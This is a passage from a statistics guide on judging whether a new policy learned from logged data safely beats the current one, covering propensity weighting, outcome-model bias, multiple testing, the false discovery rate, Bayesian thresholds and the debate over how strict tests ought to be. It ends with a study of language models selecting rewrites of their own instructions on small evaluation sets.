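
To detect missing actions, the analyst can average the weights π(a|x)/p(a|x) for each policy. The average should be close to one. Here it is 0.9 for the baseline, because a tenth of its decisions have no match in the log. The analyst can then either assume the worst (that all 400 students would have filed with a text), drop the candidate, or ask the college to randomise the missing action for a while. Komorowski and colleagues limited their program to treatments that doctors had used fairly often. They sorted patients into 750 states of health, and in 237 of them the recommended treatment still made up 5% or less of what doctors had done.

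Even a huge log can contain few relevant records. In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) compared 19 rules for setting the floor price, the lowest price at which a platform sells an advertising slot. They used a log of 53 million auctions from the iPinYou advertising platform. The log recorded the bids, so they could calculate what each auction would have earned with a higher floor if the bids had stayed the same.

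A higher floor loses a sale if the highest bid is below it, so the auctions with bids near the floor matter most. Shekhar and Howard counted these auctions and lowered each rule's lower bound by a penalty that grew as the count fell.

| Distance from the floor, in price units | Auctions within it, for the median rule | Rules with a lower bound above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 2 |
| 10 | 6,757 | 10 |
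| 200 | 20.8 million | 18 |

The estimated gains are the same in every row. Only the penalty changes, so the result depends heavily on how close to the floor an auction must be to count.

For their main result, they used a different penalty, based on the share of sales that each rule would keep. They certified one rule, eliminated 17 because their upper bounds were below the certified rule's lower bound, and labelled one unresolved. The unresolved label helps an organisation that can run a trial next, since it distinguishes a candidate with thin evidence from one that the log shows to be inferior.

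The certified rule had an estimated revenue gain of 48%, and 44% in a later season that wasn't used to choose it. It also kept 100% of the sales in that season. A floor set before the bids arrive would normally lose some sales, so the rule may depend on the logged bids, which a platform wouldn't know in time. An analyst should check that each candidate uses only information available when the decision is made.

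### Errors in the propensities or the outcome model

The college knows its propensities because it tossed the coin. Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate theirs by counting how often doctors chose each dose in each of the 750 states. They then grouped the patients in 500 different ways and re-estimated the propensities each time, keeping the recommended treatments the same. The program's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66% of these groupings. Anyone who estimates propensities should run this kind of check and report the result.

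When propensities are unknown or the weights are too noisy, many analysts use the direct method, which relies on an outcome model alone. In their 2026 paper on false promises, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 measured the gain with a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy.

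Using the same model twice inflates the gain, because the policy favours whatever the model overrates. The obvious remedy is to split the data and train a second model for the evaluation, which four of the papers did. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can fail too. On average, a policy's estimated value is too high by

$$\text{average of }\big(\hat r(x,a)-E[r|x,a]\big)\text{ over the actions the policy takes}.$$

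Splitting the data removes errors due to chance, because these differ between the two samples, but errors due to the form of the model are the same in both. A policy chosen with the first model therefore tends to take actions whose value both models overestimate.

In one of their examples, the dose ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit rises in proportion to the dose up to 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at the full dose. A straight line fits almost perfectly, because only 1% of the logged doses are above 0.99. At the full dose, the line predicts its greatest benefit, 99.5% of the true maximum, but the real benefit is zero. An analyst who fits a second line to new data gets the same wrong answer.

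A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A, and that skill helps people find work equally in both cities. With so few people in A, it is hard to tell from the records whether skill helps in general or only in B. Most flexible models use *regularisation*, which shrinks uncertain effects to keep predictions stable. Here it splits the effect of skill equally between a general effect and one specific to B. The model then predicts that skill matters only half as much in A, so sending less skilled people there seems to improve their chances. A model trained on new records has the same error, and both models predict well on the log because so few people went to A.

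Bastani and colleagues also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations, with employment chances set so that no policy could beat random placement. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 others. The models' estimated gains were around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real refugee placement. Weighting estimated the gain correctly on average, but its estimates were too noisy to be useful.

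The simulation is strong evidence against evaluating a policy with the model that chose it, or with models retrained on resampled versions of the same data. It didn't include an evaluation model trained on entirely separate data, so the case against using one rests on the constructed examples. The simulation also doesn't show that the published policies were useless. One of the research teams has since estimated the gains without an outcome model.

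An outcome model can be accurate on the log overall while its errors are concentrated in the few cases where the new policy differs from the old one. The analyst should use known propensities, and use an outcome model only as part of a doubly robust estimate. If that isn't possible, the analyst can simulate data in which no policy improves on the old one and check how large a gain the method still reports.

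### A future that differs from the past

A log shows how people responded in the past. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantee is only approximate if the situations or the responses change, and that advertisers commonly retrain their policies daily for this reason. The college could estimate each gain separately for earlier and later years, or test a fixed policy on the most recent records, as Shekhar and Howard did with their later season.

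Neither check covers changes that the new policy itself causes. Advertisers may bid less once they notice higher floors, and students may ignore texts that arrive every spring. Shekhar and Howard exclude such responses from their guarantee and recommend a live trial. An organisation that adopts a new policy can keep the old one for a random share of cases and compare the two as results come in.

### Records that depend on each other

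The usual standard error assumes independent rows. Suppose the college had tossed one coin for each class of 20 instead of one for each student, and wanted to test a policy of texting everybody. If the analyst treats the 4,000 rows as independent, the standard error is one point. But all 20 students in a class count for or against the policy together, so the real standard error is about 2.9 points, and a useless policy passes a 5% test in 29% of logs. The analyst can fix this by adding up the contributions in each class and computing the standard error from the 200 class totals.

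Records that form one long sequence are harder to handle, because they may not divide into independent groups. Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, adapt the Learn then Test recipe to this situation by changing what it tests. The ordinary recipe assumes that each candidate has one fixed average loss. They instead take the loss to be expected at each step, given everything known just before the outcome, and average it over the sequence:

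$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E\big[L_n \mid \text{everything known before outcome } n\big].$$

This is called the *average predictable risk*. $L_n$ is the loss at step n, for instance 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one. If errors are more likely in stormy weather, the expected loss rises on stormy days, and the average includes that rise. The difference between the actual and expected loss still averages zero at every step, whatever happened before. Sums of such differences behave much like sums of independent errors, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

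Suppose a forecasting rule may be wrong at most 10% of the time, and it was wrong in 80 of 1,000 forecasts. For losses between 0 and 1, the p-value from Hoeffding's inequality is

$$e^{-2N(\text{limit}-\text{observed})^2}=e^{-2\times 1000\times 0.02^2}=0.45.$$

Xu and Lu's other test uses a normal approximation and estimates the variance at each step. If the expected error rate was about 8% throughout, the test's p-value is 0.01.

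Tests of the method used seven sets of records covering electricity use, road traffic and temperature, and seven kinds of error, such as an outcome outside the forecast range. The candidates were settings such as the width of that range. Each of the 49 combinations had 2,000 runs at a family-wise error level of 10%. The normal version certified at least one bad candidate in 9.0% of runs on average, but in 11.7% for one combination. The Hoeffding version did so in only 0.01% of runs and certified nearly as many candidates, 75.3% compared with 76.7%.

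Xu and Lu also report that their method certifies candidates much closer to the risk limit than ordinary tests do. On average, the riskiest candidate it certified was 0.9 percentage points below the limit with the normal version and 1.2 with the Hoeffding version, compared with about 3 for the ordinary tests. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas, because one of the ordinary tests is a refined form of Hoeffding's and should certify every candidate that their Hoeffding version does on the same records. So the advantage must come from some other difference in how they ran the comparison.

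The certificate covers only the sequence already observed, so relying on it for future decisions still requires the future to resemble the past. The method also needs every candidate's loss at every step. Every forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but the college sees only the result of the action it took. With known propensities, the weighted contributions have the same step-by-step property, so the method should extend to policies, although these experiments don't test that.

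### Candidates that nobody counted

Suppose the college's staff submit five candidates, each the best of six variants they tried on the log. Bonferroni's limit of 1% per candidate corrects for five policies, but the staff searched 30. If all 30 are useless and their estimates are independent, at least one passes in 26% of logs instead of at most 5%. Overlap between the variants lowers that figure. Trying several outcome definitions, outcome models or ways of handling large weights adds to the search in the same way.

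Readers can't tell from the final report whether someone tried other rules on the test records first, though an oddly specific rule, such as texting students with a grade average below 2.37, is a hint that someone tried other cutoffs. The organisation can have its software record every analysis that uses the outcomes, or give the test records to someone who releases them only once.

Komorowski and colleagues openly reported building 500 versions of their program, each from a different random 80% of one hospital's records, and scoring each on the remaining 20%, about 3,400 admissions. They computed a separate 95% lower bound for each version and chose the version with the highest bound. The paper describes no correction for choosing among 500, so the bounds are not guaranteed to hold jointly. If each bound is too high 5% of the time, about 25 of the 500 will be too high on average, and choosing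 the highest bound makes it more likely that one of these is selected.

They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, its estimated value was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. Testing on new data deals with the selection problem but not with hidden causes, since doctors in the other hospitals also gave more drugs to sicker patients. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe the program as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and call for trials with real patients. A later review of sepsis treatment, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, also calls for prospective evaluation before anyone deploys such programs.

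### Repeated rounds on the same log

If an organisation runs k searches at error level α, the chance of at least one bad adoption can be as high as kα. To keep that chance to at most 5% over ten rounds, the college can use 0.5% in each. If it doesn't know how many rounds there will be, it can use levels whose sum never exceeds 5%, such as 3% divided by the square of the round number. That gives 3% in the first round, 0.75% in the second and 0.03% in the tenth.

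This is enough only if earlier results don't influence which candidates are tested again on the same records. Suppose all five of the college's lists are useless. The college picks the one that looks best in this year's log, collects another 4,000 records next year and tests that list on both years together. Because the list was chosen for a first-year result that was high by chance, it passes in about 17% of cases at the 5% level, compared with 5% if the college tests it on the second year alone. The same problem arises when a team keeps adjusting a language model against one evaluation set.

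Thomas and colleagues' system for repeated searches has two versions. *Daedalus* discards its test records each time it adopts a policy and collects new ones. *Daedalus2*, the version in their experiments, keeps them, so its later tests have more data. But Daedalus2 then tests each new candidate partly on records that influenced it, because the old test records helped decide which policy to run, and that policy produced training records that shaped the candidate. An organisation that wants the guarantee to hold beyond the first change of policy has to use only new test records after each change, as Daedalus does.

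### Too few records for an approximate test

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy evaluated on 3,855 patients. Few patients had received the whole sequence of treatments the policy would have chosen.

Correcting for many candidates makes this worse, because a stricter test depends on more extreme results, where a normal approximation is least reliable. Suppose a log has 1,000 cases, of which 5% received a treatment at random and 100 had good outcomes. The baseline policy treats everybody, a candidate treats nobody, and the treatment has no effect. On average, five of the 100 good outcomes follow treatment. If only one does, the candidate appears to be 3.7 standard errors better than the baseline, although this happens by chance in about 3% of such logs.

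| Candidates corrected for | Intended chance that this candidate passes | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.7% |

The error rate is more than twice the intended rate with one candidate, and 74 times the intended rate with the correction for 100 candidates. The analyst should report the effective sample size for both the candidate and the baseline. Here the baseline's is about 50. If either is that small, the analyst can use a guaranteed bound, test fewer candidates or collect more data. If the logged actions were randomized, the analyst can also redraw them many times with the known propensities and check how often a useless candidate looks this good.

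### Questions to ask about a claimed safe improvement

Someone who has to judge another team's claim can ask the following.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what chose the actions in the log? | People chose by judgement, and chance decided none of the cases |
| How does an obviously bad policy score with the same method? | Well, or nobody has tried |
| What are the average weight and the effective sample size, for the candidate and the baseline? | The average is well below one, or the effective sample is a few dozen |
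| Does the gain come from recorded outcomes or a model's predictions? | Predictions only |
| Which records are independent of each other? | The team treated every row as independent, although whole groups got the same action |
| How many policies, settings and outcome definitions did anyone try on this log? | Only the number in the final report |
| Has the team used these test records before? | Yes, and the earlier results influenced the new candidate |
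| Does the gain hold in the most recent records? | The team only has an average over several years |

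## Decide whether a less strict rule would serve better

Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of replacing the baseline with a worse policy. An organisation may instead care most about its average result, the share of bad policies among the many it adopts, or the gain it can safely announce. Rules designed for these aims can lead to different policies, even with the same logged data.

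### Adopt the candidate with the highest estimate

The least strict rule is to adopt the candidate with the highest estimated gain, if that estimate is above zero. Under this rule, the college would adopt E, which has an estimated gain of 80 filings.

This rule works well if the aim is low regret, with the coin toss counted among the options. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews the theory. For a single candidate and a large log, adopting whenever the estimate is above zero gives the lowest possible worst-case average regret, provided that a missed improvement counts as much as an equally large loss. With a standard error of one point, that worst case is 0.17 points, or seven filings, and it occurs when the candidate's true gain or loss is about three quarters of a point.

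Berman and colleagues recommend the same rule for several treatments. They warn that correcting the estimates for the winner's curse makes them noisier, so an organisation may be unable to tell whether the winner beats its current policy.

The rule doesn't guard against replacing the baseline with a worse policy. If all five candidates were slightly worse than the coin toss and their estimates were independent, at least one estimate would be above zero in 97% of logs, and the college would switch each time.

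### Limit the share of bad policies among those adopted

An organisation that adopts many policies at once may be able to tolerate a few bad ones. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of unsafe candidates among those that pass, counted as zero if none pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control it.

1. Sort the candidates by p-value, smallest first.
2. Compare the first p-value with α/K, the second with 2α/K, the third with 3α/K, and so on.
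3. Find the last candidate whose p-value is within its limit. It passes, and so does every candidate before it.

If the tests are independent, or positively dependent in a specific sense, the FDR is at most α. For the college's candidates, the first three limits are 1%, 2% and 3%. A and B pass, and C narrowly fails with a p-value of 3.04%. Holm's procedure gave the same result, but the two procedures differ much more when many candidates are good. With 100 candidates, the 50th p-value has to be below 2.5% under Benjamini–Hochberg and below about 0.1% under Holm.

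*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) uses FDR control for a system that adopts many policies at once. It addresses a weakness in the repeated search by Thomas and colleagues, which runs one policy at a time. Data from a single policy give precise estimates for candidates that resemble it and noisy ones for the rest, so the search keeps certifying policies similar to the current one. Collecting data with several different policies makes the precision more even across candidates without changing the average variance.

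Each round of Diverse Exploration has four steps.

1. Run all the policies that passed last time, with an equal share of the new runs each. Put a fifth of the records in a training part and the rest in a test part.
2. Learn one candidate from the whole training part and the others from random resamples of it, so that the candidates differ.
3. Test all the candidates with a t-test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.
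4. Replace the current policies with those that pass. If none pass, keep the current ones.

In a four-by-four grid task, the system certified an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, compared with 22 for a version that ran one policy at a time. In five of the 50 trials, the single-policy version never found an optimal policy. The system's total returns over all rounds were 12% higher in the grid task and 3% to 5% higher in two standard control tasks.

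Cohen and colleagues report that well under 5% of policies wrongly passed as safe. But the safety threshold was only a lower confidence bound on the average return of the current policies, so a slightly worse candidate could count as safe. In the two control tasks, each candidate also took its actions from an older policy 90% of the time, which limited how badly it could perform.

FDR control suits this system because every passing policy gets an equal share of the runs, so if one passing policy in twenty is bad, one run in twenty uses a bad policy.

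A user who deploys only one of the passing policies can choose an unsafe one much more often than the FDR suggests. Suppose the college had 20 candidates with independent estimates. Ten have true gains of 0.5 points and standard errors of 0.1 points, and the other ten have true gains just below zero and standard errors of 1.25 points. The ten good candidates nearly always pass, which raises the limit for the next p-value to 11 × 5% / 20, or 2.75%. At least one of the ten unsafe candidates then passes in 24% of logs. An unsafe candidate needs an estimated gain of about 2.4 points to pass, far above the estimates for the good candidates. A college that adopts the passing candidate with the highest estimate therefore adopts an unsafe one in 24% of logs, although the FDR is only 2.5%. With Holm's procedure, it would adopt an unsafe one in about 5% of logs.

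Even with FDR control within each search, most of the policies adopted across many searches can also still be bad, as in the earlier example where 60% were. With one candidate per search, FDR control is an ordinary test at level α.

### Adopt the candidate with the highest lower bound

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule called PoLeCe, revised in October 2026. Like the max-t procedure, PoLeCe computes simultaneous lower bounds. It then adopts the candidate with the highest bound and reports that bound as a minimum gain.

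The guarantee holds because, in 95% of logs, all of those bounds lie below their candidates' true gains at once. This includes the bound of whichever candidate comes out highest, so the chosen candidate's true gain is at least the reported minimum, with no further correction for having chosen it.

The table uses Bonferroni's critical value for five candidates, 2.326.

| Candidate | Estimated gain, in points | Standard error | Lower bound |
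|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.030 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.80 | −0.361 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.282 |
| E | 2.00 | 1.25 | −0.908 |

PoLeCe chooses A and reports a gain of at least 0.035 points, or 1.4 filings. If the college also lists the coin toss as an option, with a gain and standard error of zero, PoLeCe switches only when some candidate's lower bound is above zero, which makes it exactly as strict about switching as the max-t procedure. But max-t lets the college choose any candidate that passes, while PoLeCe picks the one with the highest lower bound.

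Chernozhukov and colleagues also limit the regret, compared with the best candidate. Call the best candidate's standard error $\text{SE}_{\text{best}}$. In 95% of logs, its estimate is at most 1.645 standard errors too low, so its lower bound is at most (2.326 + 1.645) standard errors below its true gain. The chosen candidate has a bound at least as high, and in 95% of logs its true gain is above that bound. Both statements hold together in at least 90% of logs, which gives

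$$\text{regret} \le (2.326+1.645)\times \text{SE}_{\text{best}}.$$

The noise in the other candidates doesn't matter. Under the highest-estimate rule it does, because a noisy candidate can overtake the best one by luck. The corresponding limit for that rule is

$$\text{regret} \le 1.645\times \text{SE}_{\text{best}} + 2.326\times \text{SE}_{\text{noisiest}}.$$

If B is truly the best candidate, these limits are 1.6 points for PoLeCe and 3.6 points for the highest estimate. If E is the best, both are 5.0, because E is also the noisiest. All these limits are too wide to reassure a college that hopes for one or two points. They are mainly useful for showing that a penalty for noise helps when the best candidate is also well measured.

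Which rule gains more on average also depends on E's true gain. Suppose the college is choosing between A and E, whose estimates are independent, and A's true gain is 0.5 points. If E truly gains two points, the highest-estimate rule gains 1.8 points on average and PoLeCe only 0.8, because PoLeCe picks E in 23% of logs. If E truly loses one point, the highest-estimate rule gains 0.3 points on average and PoLeCe 0.5.

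In their main application, Chernozhukov and colleagues divide a budget among American social programmes, measuring each by its benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. Among eight programmes for people over 25, a set of employment services had the highest estimate, 1.39, but its standard error was 1.11 and its lower bound was −2.14. PoLeCe instead put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, which had an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. The lower bound for the whole allocation was 1.04.

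For younger people, no programme had an estimate that was both high and precise. PoLeCe split the money almost equally between the preschool programme Head Start and a college grant. The split lowered the estimated benefit from 1.84 to 1.64, but it raised the lower bound from 0.48 to 0.76 because errors in two independent studies partly cancel out.

### Adopt if the expected gain is positive given past experience

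An organisation that has tried many policies before knows roughly how often such ideas work. A Bayesian rule combines that experience with the log. Suppose the true gains of past candidates had an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, and a new candidate's estimate has a standard error of e. If both follow normal curves, the expected gain of the new candidate is

$$\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{estimated gain}-\mu).$$

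The fraction is close to one for a precise estimate and close to zero for a noisy one, so a noisy estimate moves most of the way back to the average of past candidates. The expected gain is positive when

$$\text{estimated gain} > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this threshold and points out that adopting every positive estimate is optimal only if past candidates made no difference on average. The threshold is higher if most past candidates did harm, if they differed little from each other, or if the log is noisy. In a fixed-level test, the threshold depends only on the noise.

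The table shows the results of applying the rule to the college's candidates under two different histories. In the first, past candidates lost 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. In the second, they lost one point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Candidate | Estimated gain | Expected gain, mildly bad history | Expected gain, bad history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
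| B | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| E | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.59 |

With the first history, all five candidates have a positive expected gain and the college adopts B. With the second, it adopts A. E has the highest estimate but comes last both times.

If the history is a fair guide, this rule needs no correction for the number of candidates, because it has already shrunk each lucky estimate. But nothing limits the college's risk if it is too optimistic about its past. The college should also use a different history for each type of candidate, because a policy that affects 160 students can't gain or lose as much as one that affects 1,950.

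The rules described so far would choose as follows.

| Rule | What it controls or maximises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate above zero | Keeps worst-case regret low, treating both errors alike | E |
| Holm, then the highest estimate | Chance that any unsafe candidate passes | B |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of unsafe candidates among those that pass | A and B together |
| PoLeCe, with the coin toss as an option | Guaranteed gain, and the chance of a bad switch | A |
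| Bayesian, mildly bad history | Expected gain | B |
| Bayesian, bad history | Expected gain | A |

### Do tests favour the status quo too much?

Some economists argue that organisations shouldn't use tests to choose policies at all. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, repeats three objections from a 2016 paper with Tetenov. First, the usual error levels, 5% for a false pass and 10% to 20% for a missed improvement, have no basis in the theory of testing. Second, tests limit the probability of an error but don't account for how serious it is. Third, standard testing theory compares only two treatments, while real decisions often involve more. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) likewise calls the unequal treatment of the two errors "illogical" for making decisions.

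*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) illustrates the second objection with a medical example. Adopting a new treatment shortens the average patient's life by two thirds of a year if the treatment is worse than the old one, and rejecting it shortens that life by four years if it is better. With a 5% chance of wrongly adopting it and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the average losses are 1/30 and 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates changes the losses to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the larger loss falls from about ten months to less than two and a half.

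Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, allows losses from bad switches to count for more than missed gains. The decision-maker chooses a weight, and the best threshold makes the worst average loss from a bad switch, multiplied by that weight, equal to the worst average loss from a missed improvement. The same calculation can also find the weight that would justify a given test. Opocher gives this weight as about 102 for a 5% test and 970 for a 1% test. The table adds other error levels from the same formula, for a single list with a standard error of one point, or 40 filings.

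| Error level | Worst average loss from a missed improvement, in filings | Worst average loss from a bad switch, in filings | Implied weight on bad switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (adopt if the estimate is above zero) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 17.5 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 10% | 25.6 | 0.75 | 34 |
| 5% | 33.5 | 0.33 | 102 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 0.05 | 970 |

Few colleges would consider losing one filing through a bad switch as serious as missing 102 extra ones. With five candidate lists, Bonferroni's correction tests each at 1%, which raises the implied weight to 970. An organisation can use the table to choose its error level. If it considers a bad switch about ten times as serious as a missed gain of the same size, 20% suits it better than 5%.

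*Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) describes an older approach by Savage and Lindley, who minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates. In 1960 Arrow proposed making the two rates equal. Suppose a list either gains two points or makes no difference, and the estimate of its gain has a standard error of one point. Arrow's rule is then to adopt the list if the estimate is above one point, which gives each error a probability of 16%.

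However, the weight of 102 overstates how unreasonable a 5% test is. Tetenov's criterion compares the worst case for each error, as if every true gain were equally worth guarding against, but in practice most proposals may be bad. Suppose past lists lost 0.41 points on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, so that about one in five was an improvement. With a standard error of one point, the Bayesian rule then sets its threshold at 1.645 points, the same as a 5% test, even though it weights both kinds of loss equally. Kohavi lists even lower success rates, 8% to 10%, for large technology companies, so a strict test may be sensible for a mature product even if its owner has no special attachment to the status quo.

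Manski's point about the size of losses also needs qualifying, because a test does take some account of size. A policy far worse than the baseline rarely passes. But the test does not distinguish a missed gain of four years from one of four days.

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, which they revised in October 2026, defend tests from the viewpoint of someone who relies on another person's analysis. An analyst recommends a policy together with a *certificate*, an upper limit on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The decision-maker knows the loss C of the current policy and adopts the recommendation only if the certified loss is at most C. If losses range from 0 to 1, then

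$$\text{expected loss} \le C+\alpha(1-C).$$

The decision-maker's loss can exceed C only if they adopt a policy whose certificate is wrong. This happens with probability at most α, and the loss then exceeds C by at most 1 − C.

Suppose the college measures loss as the share of students who don't file, so C is 0.60. At α = 5%, the expected loss is at most 0.62, so the average filing rate is at least 38%. The rate could therefore fall by two points on average, as much as the college hopes to gain. The limit is this loose because it allows for a policy under which nobody files. If no candidate could lower the filing rate by more than three points, the same argument would limit the average fall to 5% of three points, or six filings.

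Andrews and Chen note that this adoption rule is the same as a test at level α. They also admit that someone who cares only about the worst case should never switch, since keeping the current policy adds no risk. The limit is therefore a reason to think that a test leaves room for improvements at little extra risk, but it doesn't prove that the test strikes the best balance.

They derive a less strict rule for a decision-maker who gives some weight to the worst case and some to their own beliefs. If those beliefs are optimistic enough, the decision-maker adopts every policy whose certified loss is at most C and sometimes one whose certified loss is somewhat higher. The more weight the decision-maker gives to the worst case, the less often they adopt a policy with a certified loss above C. With enough weight on the worst case, they never switch.

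In another example, they use the same normally distributed estimate and look for the decision with the best certificate. This is a one-sided test if loss means a low outcome, but if loss means regret, so that a missed improvement also counts, it is to adopt the new policy whenever the estimate is above zero, whatever the value of α. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether failing to improve is a loss, which statistics can't settle.

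### Reversible and irreversible choices

How long each error lasts can matter more than the error level. Suppose a list is equally likely to gain or lose one point, and the estimate of its effect has a standard error of one point. If the college adopts the list whenever the estimate is positive, it decides wrongly in 16% of logs, whether the list is good or bad. If it uses a 5% test instead, it adopts a bad list in 0.4% of logs and fails to adopt a good one in 74%. The table gives the average loss in filings, assuming that an error lasting one year ends when the college discovers the truth.

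| How long the errors last | Adopt if the estimate is above zero | 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Both last one year | 6 | 15 |
| A bad switch lasts ten years, a missed improvement one | 35 | 16 |
| A missed improvement lasts ten years, a bad switch one | 35 | 148 |

The first row roughly matches the college's situation. The college can go back to the coin toss next spring, so Manski's argument for treating the errors alike is strong. But it will notice a bad switch only if it keeps measuring, and otherwise even a policy that is easy to withdraw can stay in place for years.

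A strict test makes sense when a commitment is hard to undo, as in the second row. Ponomarev and Semenova mention a firm that is deciding whether to build a job-training centre and wants to keep the risk of a false adoption below α. The firm can build next year if the evidence improves, but once it builds, it can't easily get its money back. If a failure could be ruinous, Andrews and Chen's limit also supports a smaller α, because the limit grows with the largest possible loss.

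In the third row, the log is the organisation's only chance to improve, and a strict rule has a serious downside. The medical example is similar, because a patient who dies without the better treatment can't try it later. Whether an irreversible decision is a reason to favour the baseline therefore depends on which of the two errors is permanent.

The other rules also depend on decisions being reversible. Diverse Exploration can accept a few bad policies because it tests new ones in the next round. If a Bayesian rule is based on a mistaken view of the past, the organisation will correct the error by continuing to measure results and update that view, but it can't do so if it makes one permanent decision.

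Often the decision-maker can also collect more data before deciding. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies a decision-maker who can adopt a policy, reject it or pay for a follow-up study. Under the best rule, the decision-maker rejects the policy below a lower threshold, adopts it above an upper one and collects more data in between. The result also holds if harmful adoptions count for more than missed gains.

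E is the college's most obvious candidate for a follow-up because its estimated gain is large but very uncertain. A second year of coin tosses on the same terms would give an independent estimate with the same standard error of 1.25 points. If E truly gains two points, it would pass a single 5% test on the new records about half the time.

### A test case: language models that rewrite their own instructions

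Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change, scoring it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score rises. Hu and Tang studied this with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The *greedy* rule kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a selection set. This set had 16, 64 or 256 items and stayed the same in every round. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 separate items.

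They fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study in advance. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each version of the procedure. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). With 16 selection items, the final score under the greedy rule was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the separate items. With 256 selection items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

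The obvious remedy would be a stricter rule for accepting changes, but none of those tested improved the final result.

| Rule, compared with greedy | Difference in final accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Bayesian threshold based on a pilot study, all four combinations | −2.1 (standard error 1.1) |
| Choose on half of the selection set, confirm on the other half, all four combinations | −1.6 (standard error 1.2) |
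| 5% test, TREC, smaller model | −7.4 |
| 5% test, TREC, larger model | −12.3 |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The 5% test did much worse because it was far too strict for so few items. It counts only the items that one instruction gets right and the other gets wrong. With 16 items, a new instruction has to fix at least five answers without breaking any, which is a rise of at least 31 points in its score.

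In exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was usually a real improvement, while later ones were mostly harmful. A strict test can therefore block the change that matters most. Hu and Tang suggest that the greedy rule may also become stricter by itself, because once an instruction with a lucky score is in place, later versions have to beat that inflated score. They didn't isolate this effect.

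These results are evidence against using a strict test at every step of a reversible search that uses few resources and very little data. They are much weaker evidence about control of the family-wise error rate, because none of the rules provided it. The tests treated the best of four candidates as if it were the only one, and they reused the same items in every round. Hu and Tang state that both practices invalidate the error level. Bonferroni's correction for all 80 candidates in a 20-round run would require a new instruction to fix at least 11 of the 16 answers without breaking any. Even this wouldn't guarantee control, because the earlier scores influence which candidates come later.

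The study also compared average final accuracy, whereas family-wise control limits the chance of ending up below the starting point. The greedy rule did not provide this protection on Banking77, where four of the eight runs with 16 items ended with a worse instruction than they started with, even though the selection score rose by 12.5 points on average. The risk is greater when the starting instruction is already good. In a separate experiment with a newer model and a competent starting instruction, the reported gains from the greedy rule with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes in the first four runs were −2.2 and 0.0.

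An organisation can search greedily and still protect its baseline if it splits its data, as described earlier, and tests only the final version on items not used in the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias in the reported gain and left a typical error of 5.7 points. With an error of that size, a final test at the 5% level would pass a true gain of 15 points about 84% of the time, but a gain of four points only about 17% of the time. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items.
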